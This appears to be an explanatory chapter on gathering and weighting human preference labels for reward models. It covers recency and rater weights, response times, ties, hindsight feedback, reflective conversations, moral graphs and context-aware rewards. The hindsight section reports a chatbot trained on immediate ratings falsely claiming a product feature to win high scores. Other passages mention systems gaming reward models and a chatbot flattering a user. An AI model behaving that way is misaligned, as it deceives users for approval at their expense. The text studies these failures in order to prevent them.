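A developer who thinks that some judgements deserve more authority than others can act on that view without collecting any new data. Ordinary training gives every preference pair the same influence. A weighted method multiplies each pair's penalty by a label weight w:

total penalty = sum over all pairs of w × (−ln P(chosen over rejected))

Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary penalty. A weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset.

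### Seven quick votes and three considered ones

Suppose ten people compare replies A and B. Seven choose A within a few seconds, and three choose B after checking the facts. The total penalty is lowest when the model's predicted share for A equals A's share of the total weight. The fitted score gap is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's.

| Weight of a quick vote | Weight of a considered vote | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share choosing A |
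|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ln(7/3) = 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | 3 | ln(7/9) = −0.25 | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | ln(21/3) = 1.95 | 88% |

B wins if a considered vote counts for more than 7/3 (about 2.3) quick votes. The ten votes don't show whether the weight should be 2 or 3, but that choice determines which reply the model learns to prefer, so it needs a separate justification.

The two groups of voters probably responded to different things. Perhaps A reads better and B is more accurate. Noise in the quick votes is a less likely explanation, because noise pulls votes towards an even split and all seven quick votes went to A. If the quick voters favoured B but answered at random, the chance of all seven choosing A would be 1 in 128. Setting the weight therefore means deciding which of these qualities should count, and that decision has to be based on an outside check of the facts or an argument about the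 authority of reflection.

Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. By a standard formula from survey statistics, ten votes with these weights of 1 and 3 give about as much precision as 7.5 equally weighted votes. Most pairs in a real dataset get only one vote, so the weights act indirectly, through patterns shared across pairs. If hurried annotators tend to pick confident replies and careful ones accurate replies, the weights change how much the reward model rewards confidence in every reply it scores.

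### Newer labels

When preferences may have changed since the first labels came in, a simple response is to trust newer labels more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO in this way. A label from time t gets the weight

w = γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest label has a weight of 1. If time runs in weeks and γ is 0.95, a label about 14 weeks older counts half as much, and one a year older counts 7% as much. The closer γ is to 1, the closer the method is to ordinary DPO. Forgetting has a price, because a developer who collects the same number of labels every week never has more total weight than 20 weeks of new labels would provide, however long the archive.

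Son and colleagues assume only a limit on the total amount that preferences change, so the method doesn't need a theory of how they change. For a simple class of models, they prove that the loss from using old data depends on that limit. They then tested the method on datasets with simulated drift, in which the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another, or from one group's opinions to another's, either suddenly or gradually. The weighted method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences drifted, and matched it when they didn't.

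In a simulation like this, the newest labels are right by construction, because the test measures agreement with the latest source. Real labels, however, can get worse with time. Under this weighting, a participant in the kidney study who had stopped reading most of the facts by the fifth session would have had the most influence when she was most tired. Son and colleagues openly state that they chose to treat present preferences as the most important. They also note that future users will still get a model aligned to preferences from their past.

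A label's age is a crude sign that it is out of date. Someone may want distances in kilometres all her life but change her mind about news sources within a month. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots keep up with a user's changing preferences, uses generated conversations spread over six months. It tracks the day each preference last came up and links each changed preference to an event in the user's life. If someone has had a baby since labelling restaurants, that is a better reason to discount those labels than their age alone.

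### Steadier raters and more expert ones

Suppose one of two replies really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one before any ratings, and raters make independent mistakes. A rater who is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who guesses at random gets 0.

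Developers rarely know how often an annotator is right, but they can repeat questions and measure how often she gives her usual answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time, and these could include the repeated questions. But an annotator can be consistent without being accurate. If she always picked the longer reply, she would be perfectly consistent, and the formula would give her infinite weight.

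Weighting labels by consistency could also favour simpler ways of judging. In the kidney study, people with steady answers tended to rely on few facts, while many of those who wavered used more. Giving the steady people more weight would therefore move a model towards simpler rules. This would be an improvement if the others were careless, but not if they had noticed that the choice was hard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

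Expertise is easier to record. MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, has four annotations for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A developer could train separate models on the same pairs, counting each expert vote once, twice or four times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used the dataset to test other signals, and drew one of the four annotations at random for training, regardless of the annotator's expertise.

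Their evaluation would be a poor test of expert weights because it used the majority verdict of all four annotators and left out ties. If both experts disagree with both crowdworkers, the vote is tied, so the test would omit the pairs on which expert weights matter most. A better test would use questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a dose was safe. A pharmacist's training is a good reason to trust her on the dose, but hardly on whether the reply sounded kind. Giving her overall choice more weight raises the influence of both opinions.

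### How strong a preference was

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from signs of how strongly people prefer one reply to another. The method takes a group of comparisons, such as those made by one annotator, and sorts them from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. It puts an anchor with a score gap of 0 at the bottom and trains the reward model to reproduce the whole order, rather than multiplying penalties by a fixed number.

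For example, suppose the model currently predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for two comparisons. If the first also has the stronger signal, the probability of the observed order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49

If the second has the stronger signal, the probability is 0.22. The penalty is then larger, and training raises the second gap relative to the first. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

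Because only the order within a group matters, a slow reader's times need not be comparable with a fast reader's. Kaufmann and colleagues first simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank did as well as the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Another method, which assumed a single formula linking response time to preference strength, did worse than ignoring time.

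They then trained reward models on the real MultiPref annotations and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models give better replies higher scores. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| Signal used to order the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength the annotator stated ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
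| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

The method that uses stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gain may be small partly because the method learns only from pairs of comparisons with different strengths, and a third of the comparisons could not be paired this way.

Agreement worked much better, allowing the method to match Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But calculating agreement takes four annotations per pair, while the Bradley-Terry model used one, so the method needed nearly three times as many labels. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a demonstration of what a good signal could do. Agreement is also different from the strength of one person's preference. Their formula gives the same score to four slight preferences for A as to three clear preferences for A and one clear preference for B. The score is also the same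 whichever of the four annotations goes into training, so the method treats a lone vote for B as just as strong a preference as a vote for A from the same pair.

### What a slow answer means

Response time is easy to record, and psychologists have a well-established theory of how it relates to strength of preference. In a drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options accumulates evidence until the total reaches the threshold for one of them. The total fluctuates randomly but tends to drift towards the option she values more. The drift is faster when the difference in value is bigger, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests that the options were close.

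*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a simple version of this model. If r is the score gap and the thresholds are at 1 and −1, the chance of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap doubled. The average time to decide is tanh(r) / r.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
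|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish a score gap of 2 from a gap of 3, because nearly everyone picks the better option in both cases. But the average time people take to choose is almost a third shorter when the gap is 3. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the score gap exactly.

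Using that identity directly would carry any error in the estimated average time over into the scores. Sawarni and colleagues instead start with a rough estimate of each gap, based on choices alone, and correct it according to whether the answer was faster or slower than expected. Suppose the rough estimate is 2 and the expected time is 0.5. An answer for the first option after 0.5 units leaves the estimate at 2, one after 0.2 units raises it to 3.2, and one after 0.8 units lowers it to 0.8. They prove that, with this correction, small errors in the rough estimates have only a second-order effect on the final scores.

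Their method beat the standard one in every setting they tried, including a large dataset of generated images. But all these experiments used choices and response times simulated with the drift-diffusion model itself, so they show only that the method works if annotators behave like the model.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use response time, but to help a model predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer network can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The network averages the choices and converts the average to a preference strength with a fixed linear rule, but the true relationship between the two is curved. In the simplest case, preferences of strength 1, 2 and 4 produce averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A linear rule that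 is correct for strength 1 estimates strength 2 as 1.65 and strength 4 as 2.09.

Sun and colleagues report that adding response times removes this error and improves results on data from real human decisions. They say that even expressive networks cannot adapt from choices alone, but their proof covers only the simple network. In the case just described, a network that could learn the curve would recover all three strengths without response times.

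The theory behind these methods conflicts with the idea that considered votes should count more. Under a drift-diffusion model, quick votes indicate strong preferences and slow votes indicate weak ones, so a developer might count the seven quick votes for A triple, giving a gap of 1.95 in favour of A. A developer who took slowness as a sign of care might instead count the three slow votes for B triple, giving a gap of 0.25 in favour of B.

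Both interpretations can be true of a single answer. Someone who spends two minutes checking two replies and concludes that they are almost equally good has a considered judgement and a weak preference. Ideally, her label would record a small gap and still count for a lot. But one number can't show both how strong her preference is and how carefully she judged. A developer would need other evidence of care, such as whether she opened the sources or ran the code.

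In MultiPref, annotation time was a poor indicator of either. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in for preference strength and compared it with each annotator's times. The typical correlation was about −0.08. Drift-diffusion theory predicts a negative correlation, but one this small accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Time correlated much more strongly with text length (0.47), and the recorded times also included filling in other ratings and writing justifications. Ordering the comparisons by time was no better than ordering them at random (see the table of scores).

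Response times might be more useful where people only choose between replies. But an annotator may still answer quickly either because one reply is plainly better or because she isn't reading, and someone paid by the task has a reason not to read. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared times across all annotators instead of within each one, the results on held-out pairs were worse than those for a random order. The researchers suggest that some fast annotators may have given poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences.

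### Letting people say they can't decide

Forcing an undecided person to choose gives her answer the same weight as a firm one, while discarding her answer gives it a weight of 0. Flanigan and Si simulated both approaches and a third, in which the learner records the indecision and uses it.

The simulated people compared candidates described by five features, and a learner tried to work out how much each feature mattered to them. In the first experiment, people had to choose even when they were undecided. Some tossed a coin, some went by their most important feature, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned rules lost an average of 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.6% of the available value, respectively, but the worst single-case losses were 21%, 17% and 39%.

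In a second experiment, people could report being undecided. The learner chose the most informative question each time. Its error was the sum of the differences between the true and learned importance of the features, which can't exceed 2. At a moderate level of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced people to choose still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, although its simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. One that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

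Indecision is informative because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on how important one factor is to a person relative to another. Suppose one candidate is better by 0.6 on urgency and the other by 0.3 on expected benefit. If a person picks the first, we learn only that benefit is less than about twice as important to her as urgency. If she is torn, it must be about twice as important. Whether the simulated people said why they were undecided made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button might be enough.

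Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may use such a button to avoid effort. The benefit may also be smaller when the learner can't choose its questions, and forced choices did better in the simulations when people were undecided about nearly everything. Still, the results are a good reason to keep ties. In MultiPref, 26% of the annotations were ties. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded them but suggest that later work could treat ties as evidence of small differences.

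### Reweighting or asking again

Weighting can only change how much existing labels count. If people changed their minds after the last batch was collected, every label is out of date, and recency weighting favours the newest of them. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which preferences shifted while the reward model stayed fixed, and the system learned to earn high scores in ways people didn't want. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgements over time instead of once, partly because people often learn whether a reply was useful only after acting on it.

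A simulation in *PEARL* (2026) suggests that new evidence can help when some users' preferences change and others' don't. The tastes of 75% of the users reversed over three rounds and then settled. For one of these users, an item valued at 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 would fall to about 3.7, then 2.3, then 1. The proposed method spent the first rounds trying options whose value had become uncertain. By the tenth round, it was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose the option that currently looked best.

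However, replacing 10,000 labels at $5 each costs $50,000, while changing their weights costs almost nothing. A cheaper plan than replacing them all is to ask some of the old questions again. Suppose a developer repeats 400 comparisons with the same people after a day and another 400 after six months, and finds that 18% of answers change after a day and 30% after six months. The 18% measures ordinary wavering. The extra 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6, estimate how much people's views have changed.

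The same annotators have to judge the same replies both times. A new batch typically has different annotators and different replies from the last one, so a difference between the batches could come from the new annotators or from better replies.

The developer can also use the repeated answers to choose the weights, by training with several values of γ and keeping the one that best predicts the new answers, instead of guessing how fast old labels lose their value. This is probably the best use of recency weights, because it uses a small fresh sample to check a method that makes a large old dataset more useful. But it justifies the weights only if the newest answers are the ones that should count. If annotators have become bored, the procedure will select the γ that best predicts the answers they give when bored.

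### Judgements nobody was asked to make

However a developer weights the votes, the weighted share for a reply lies between the lowest and highest shares among the groups of voters. With seven quick votes for A and three considered votes for B, the developer can set A's share anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If every group gave the same answer, the weights have no effect. If the man with the wedding speech had given all his labels in the evening, the developer could not find out what he thought the next morning by reweighting them.

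The woman with two food parcels is a harder case because the problem arises even if she never changes her mind. Counting her answers three times gives more weight to her tendency to choose the relative, but it doesn't reveal that she wants each person to get one parcel. The man who cares only about family gives the same answers, and if their labels and weights are identical, training produces the same model.

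Her response times might show that she found the questions harder than he did, but they wouldn't show that equality was the reason. A developer could pick weights that happened to give one parcel to each person, but would already have to know what she wanted to know that these weights were right.

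## Methods that change the conditions of judgement

A developer has to ask the man in the morning to find out what he thinks of his wedding speech then, and has to ask the woman about both parcels to find out that she wants each person to get one. Researchers have proposed collecting new judgements like these by letting raters see the consequences of a reply, talk through their reasons, compare values, know who is asking, or say how the whole system should behave.

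### Rating advice after seeing the result

A shopper who asks a chatbot for advice usually rates the conversation as soon as it ends. She hasn't yet used what she bought, so her rating depends on a prediction, which the chatbot's claims shape. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model simulate the customer's decision and its consequences, and asking the rater for feedback only after seeing them.

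The experiments used three advising tasks, about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the list of features, which left some unspecified. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

A customer who buys nothing gets a benefit of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one example, the customer requires 8K resolution. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have it, and the list doesn't give the resolution of B ($1,010). Buying C is worth 1 and buying A is worth 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, so the customer bought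 B, which is worth −1 if the claim is false. The same model trained with hindsight recommended C.

A larger language model played both the customer and the judge during training and produced 11,000 comparisons for each task. These are the results for one small chatbot on the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
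| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by a weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers gave the chatbot trained on immediate feedback almost perfect ratings, although they would have been better off buying nothing. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered benefit, while training on hindsight raised benefit.

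Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
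| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement can matter a great deal. However, the researchers assigned each person a requirement, and nobody spent their own money. Before the second rating, people learned that they had been wrong about a product, but they did not have to reconsider what they wanted. If an outcome also changes what people want, hindsight feedback has the same problem as the video service, whose user was grateful for the rumours she had learned to like.

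The human study tested only the finished chatbots, because the training labels came from the simulated judge. To check that judge, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the judge agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish much, since a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it on all ten.

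### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in the customer's own prediction. The chatbot can persuade a customer to expect too much, but it can't influence a simulator that never reads the conversation. Benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 with the weaker simulator, which supports their argument.

But training can still reward a chatbot for a simulator error it didn't cause. Suppose the simulator predicts that a cheap pair of headphones will last five years, when they actually break after one. Raters will see a contented owner every time, and training will favour a chatbot that recommends those headphones. Collecting more labels would average out random errors, but it strengthens the effect of a consistent one. In the shopping task, the simulator mainly had to be right about whether a product had a feature. It is much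 harder to predict what will happen to someone who follows advice to leave her job.

A theorem in the same paper deals with how far ahead the simulation needs to run. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step lies within a range of width R. Stopping after N steps then changes the estimated difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

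With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and about 0.05 when N is 50. The theorem assumes that the simulated steps are correct, so it does not rule out the problem in the headphones example.

Even an accurate simulation can leave out something the rater needs. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both had them, at $950 and $770 respectively. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only A qualified, and she bought it. Seeing the outcome would confirm that the racks adjust and leave her satisfied, but she would not learn that she had paid $180 too much. The researchers also trained chatbots with a fuller version of hindsight, in which the rater gets all the relevant information. Few real customers have that information, but a simulation can supply it when someone has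 a complete list of the options.

### A conversation that becomes a reward model

Seeing consequences helps someone less if she hasn't worked out what she values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a conversation to help her work this out, then bases her personal reward model on the transcript.

The user names a value, such as respect. The system groups clips of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows her a typical clip from each group. She says whether the agent acted respectfully and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others. She says which of these features matter to her, and if this changes her view, she goes through the clips again.

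Once the user's view has settled, the system looks for the clip it is least sure about. It measures uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". A clip with probabilities of 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 95% and 5% has an uncertainty of 0.1. The user judges the most uncertain clip and explains why. From then on, the language model reads the entire conversation before it judges each new clip.

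In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid world respected its neighbours. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 scenes. The researchers used up to 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks for comparison and tested the methods on scenes they had held back.

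| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The percentages for respect are the average of the accuracy on respectful scenes and the accuracy on disrespectful ones, so guessing would score 50%. The conversation helped in both studies, but the size of the gain in the second is uncertain (between 4 and 27 points) because it had nine participants. Ordinary learning from labels did worse than the conversation on respect, which participants disagreed about more, but clearly better on the car.

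Blair and colleagues stress that their method needs few examples, four per person in the first study and six in the second, but it doesn't save people's time. The conversation about the car took 18 minutes on average. At the speed people labelled scenes, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, and the network trained on them was 14 points more accurate than their method. For respect, the conversation took 16 minutes, against about eight for the labels, and improved accuracy by nine points.

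The interviewer may also have created some of the preferences that the method later predicted. The researchers report that the system's suggestions shaped several people's definitions of respect, and regard this as a benefit of reflection. For example, a woman might judge respect by whether the agent stays in its own orchard. If the system suggests also considering whether the agent collects garbage before picking apples, she might like the idea and label the test scenes accordingly. A reward model that includes the conversation will then predict her labels better than one that doesn't, whether the suggestion uncovered something she already valued or gave her a new rule.

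Only seven of the 21 people in the respect study, and one of the nine in the car study, went through the clips a second time, so most people probably didn't feel that their view had changed. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people to label the same scenes before and after the conversation and, as with AI guides to deliberation, by randomly splitting the group in half and giving each half different suggestions. Labels collected a week later would show which changes lasted.

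### Which of two values is wiser

Blair and colleagues build a separate model for each person. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a moral graph, which combines what many people value into one training target without counting which value is most popular. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second consideration reflects a value in this sense.

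A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a difficult question and asks about choices she has made or people she admires. It then writes a values card, a short list of what she attends to. Two people who both value honesty may get different cards, because one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to how a listener might misunderstand her.

Next, participants read stories written by a language model. In each story, a character changes from acting on one value to acting on another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants say whether the character became wiser. Here, one value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context, for example because it makes clear what was important about the other. If most participants say the character became wiser, the graph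 gets a link from the old value to the new one.

PageRank, a method that search engines have used to rank web pages, turns the links into a ranking. Each value gets a basic score and passes a share of its total to the values that people consider wiser. In a simplified example about a child who won't do his homework, the basic score is 1 and the share is 85%.

| Value | Links from | Score |
|---|---|---|
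| Setting strict rules | None | 1 |
| Offering rewards | None | 1 |
| Inspiring discipline | Strict rules, rewards | 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 |
| Igniting curiosity | Inspiring discipline | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

Curiosity has one link and discipline has two, but curiosity ranks first because its link comes from a highly ranked value. The ranking assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, so if curiosity is wiser than discipline, and discipline is wiser than strict rules, then curiosity should be wiser than strict rules. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over a single step and say it needs more testing.

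### What 500 Americans endorsed

The trial involved 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered one of three questions, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January 2021. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop of links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. In comparison groups of 300 people each, participants voted on one another's short statements instead, and the moral graph got better ratings on every relevant survey question.

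The ranking also gave some weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as the researchers included more links, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This evidence covers one value on one question, and only 22% of those participants expressed it.

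The researchers showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers describe this as participants endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant could accept the result as fair and still think the others had judged wrongly.

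The stories are the weakest part of the process. A language model selects values that might be improvements on others, then writes a story designed to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so readers may agree because the story is persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving half the readers a story about the opposite change, from curiosity to discipline. If those readers also thought the character had become wiser, the link between the two values would reflect the writing more than the values.

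A published interview shows how a card can also fail to capture what a person meant. A Christian participant who called abortion murder received a card instructing the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The interviewer assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, although the study was meant to build a shared target. She accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card does not include that restriction.

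To train a model, a developer could identify the context of each reply, look up the highest-ranked card for that context, and have a person or a language model score how well the reply follows the card. The 2024 paper leaves this step to future work. It reports that training on a larger graph was already under way, but that it was not yet known whether users would prefer the resulting model. The survey results therefore concern the values and the process, and people could endorse both and still dislike how a model applied the values.

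### Saying who is asking

The links in a moral graph hold only in a stated context, and a developer can attach a context to ordinary preference pairs too. Suppose the request is "Explain how vaccines work". Reply A compares the immune system to castle guards in two sentences, and reply B describes antigens and memory cells in four paragraphs. Some annotators imagine a child asking, and others imagine a nursing student.

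| What annotators know | Share choosing A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is eight years old | 95% | 2.9 |
| The reader is a nursing student | 10% | −2.2 |
| Nothing, and 80% imagine the child | 78% | 1.3 |

The last row comes from averaging over what people imagine: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. An ordinary reward model would learn a moderate preference for A, which neither group has. A context-conditioned reward model also takes the context as input. The two opposite labels then no longer conflict, because the model can score A higher for the child and B higher for the student.

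In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide the task into choosing a context and judging replies within it. They found that existing models benefited from a stated context but didn't take full account of it, and that a reward model trained for the purpose did better than GPT-4 on the datasets they tested. The division helps locate mistakes. A model that judges perfectly within each context will still give the nursing student the reply about castle guards if it guesses wrongly who is asking.

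The context given to the reward model can also state who already has the other parcel, which the woman's inseparable preference depends on. This works well when decisions come one after another and the earlier results fit in a sentence.

Stating the context describes the problem of preferences that change under reflection, but does not solve it. A reward model could learn that the man wants praise in the evening and criticism the next morning, but a chatbot trained with that reward model might praise the speech whenever he asked in the evening.

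### Asking about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, a method designed for inseparable preferences. The person first describes in her own words how the system should and shouldn't behave. The learner turns each priority into a formula that scores complete rules. It then asks her to make ordinary comparisons and explain her answers, and adds any new priorities that come up. Each time it adds a priority, it reinterprets all her earlier answers.

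For example, suppose the person who wanted Ada to get 55% of two goods and Ben to get 45% also wants Ben to have the first good, because Ben needs it sooner. Suppose Ben having the first good is worth 0.3, whoever gets the second. The priority about shares has a weight of 0.8, and the one about Ben's need has a weight of 0.2.

| First good | Second good | Shares | Ben's need | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
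| Ada | Ada | −0.405 | 0 | −0.324 |
| Ada | Ben | −0.005 | 0 | −0.004 |
| Ben | Ada | −0.005 | 0.3 | 0.056 |
| Ben | Ben | −0.605 | 0.3 | −0.424 |

He picks Ada when asked about the first good alone. If he averages over who might get the second good, the priority about shares favours her by 0.1, or 0.08 after weighting, which outweighs the 0.06 for Ben's need. He also picks Ada for the second good. A learner that scores each case separately gives her both goods.

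A priority-aware learner instead uses the same answers to infer w, the weight on shares. Choosing Ada for the first good means that 0.1w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), so w must be above 0.75. The learner then compares complete rules and finds that, for every weight between 0.75 and 1, the best rule gives Ben the first good and Ada the second. This contradicts the respondent's answer about the first good, but it serves both of his priorities.

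The method can't measure how much the woman with the parcels cares about equality by asking about one parcel at a time. Flanigan and Si limit their proposal to priorities whose weights can be inferred from comparisons, and say that the others need richer questions. One question about both parcels would help a great deal in her case. If equality has weight w and family has weight 1 − w, one parcel each is worth w + 0.5(1 − w) and giving both to the relative is worth 1 − w, so she prefers one each if w is above one third.

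The proposal depends on people being able to say what they care about. Flanigan and Si think it reasonable to assume that people will most readily mention their most important priorities. There is reason to doubt this, since participants in the kidney study said that more facts mattered to them than their choices seemed to depend on, and the order in which philosophers saw cases changed the principles they endorsed. Translating priorities into formulas can also go wrong, because "treat people equally" might mean equal shares, equal chances or equal help for equal need. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner should stay uncertain about the formula and ask more questions when the difference would affect a decision. They accept that people may have no exact numbers in mind, but argue that a rough version of someone's own priorities may still be more faithful than a model that can't represent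 them.

They haven't tested the method on people. The learner in their simulations already had the priorities, so it didn't need the interview or the translation.

### Comparing the five

| Method | What it can repair | Cost in people's time | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | Ratings that rest on false hopes | About 5 minutes per shopping decision | Large gain in benefit for 200 people on one task |
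| Reflective conversation | One person's unstated or unsettled views | 16 to 18 minutes per person | Gains of 9 and 12 points in studies of 21 and 9 people |
| Moral graph | Conflicts between values in a given context | About 15 minutes per person | Endorsement by most of 500 people, but no results from a trained model |
| Stated context | Labels that conflict because people imagined different situations | Describing the context, and a new label for each one | Better judgements within stated contexts on test datasets |
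| Priority-aware learning | Missing priorities about a whole rule | Unknown, but includes an interview | None from people |

The trials measured different things, so their results don't rank the methods. The conversation trial measured how well the method predicted a person's later labels, and the moral graph trial measured whether participants approved of the result. An influential interviewer could increase both. The hindsight trial also measured whether people got what they had asked for, which doesn't depend on how they felt about the chatbot. Its evidence is therefore the most convincing, but the researchers could measure this only because they had set the goal themselves.

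Five minutes per decision is much longer than a quick preference label takes, but a developer needn't spend that long on every reply. She could collect immediate and hindsight ratings for a few hundred conversations, find the kinds of advice where the two ratings differ, and use the slower method only for those. Similarly, she could interview a small group about their values and priorities, then write comparisons that show the relevant background to everyone else.

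Better questions won't be enough if the trained system lacks the information the person had. Suppose the woman tells an interviewer that each person should get one parcel. A chatbot that allocates the parcels in separate conversations, with no record in either of what it did in the other, can't reliably follow her wishes, however well its developer understands them. It needs either a rule fixed in advance, such as giving the first parcel to the relative and the second to the stranger, or a record of its earlier decision. Training would also have to score the two decisions together.
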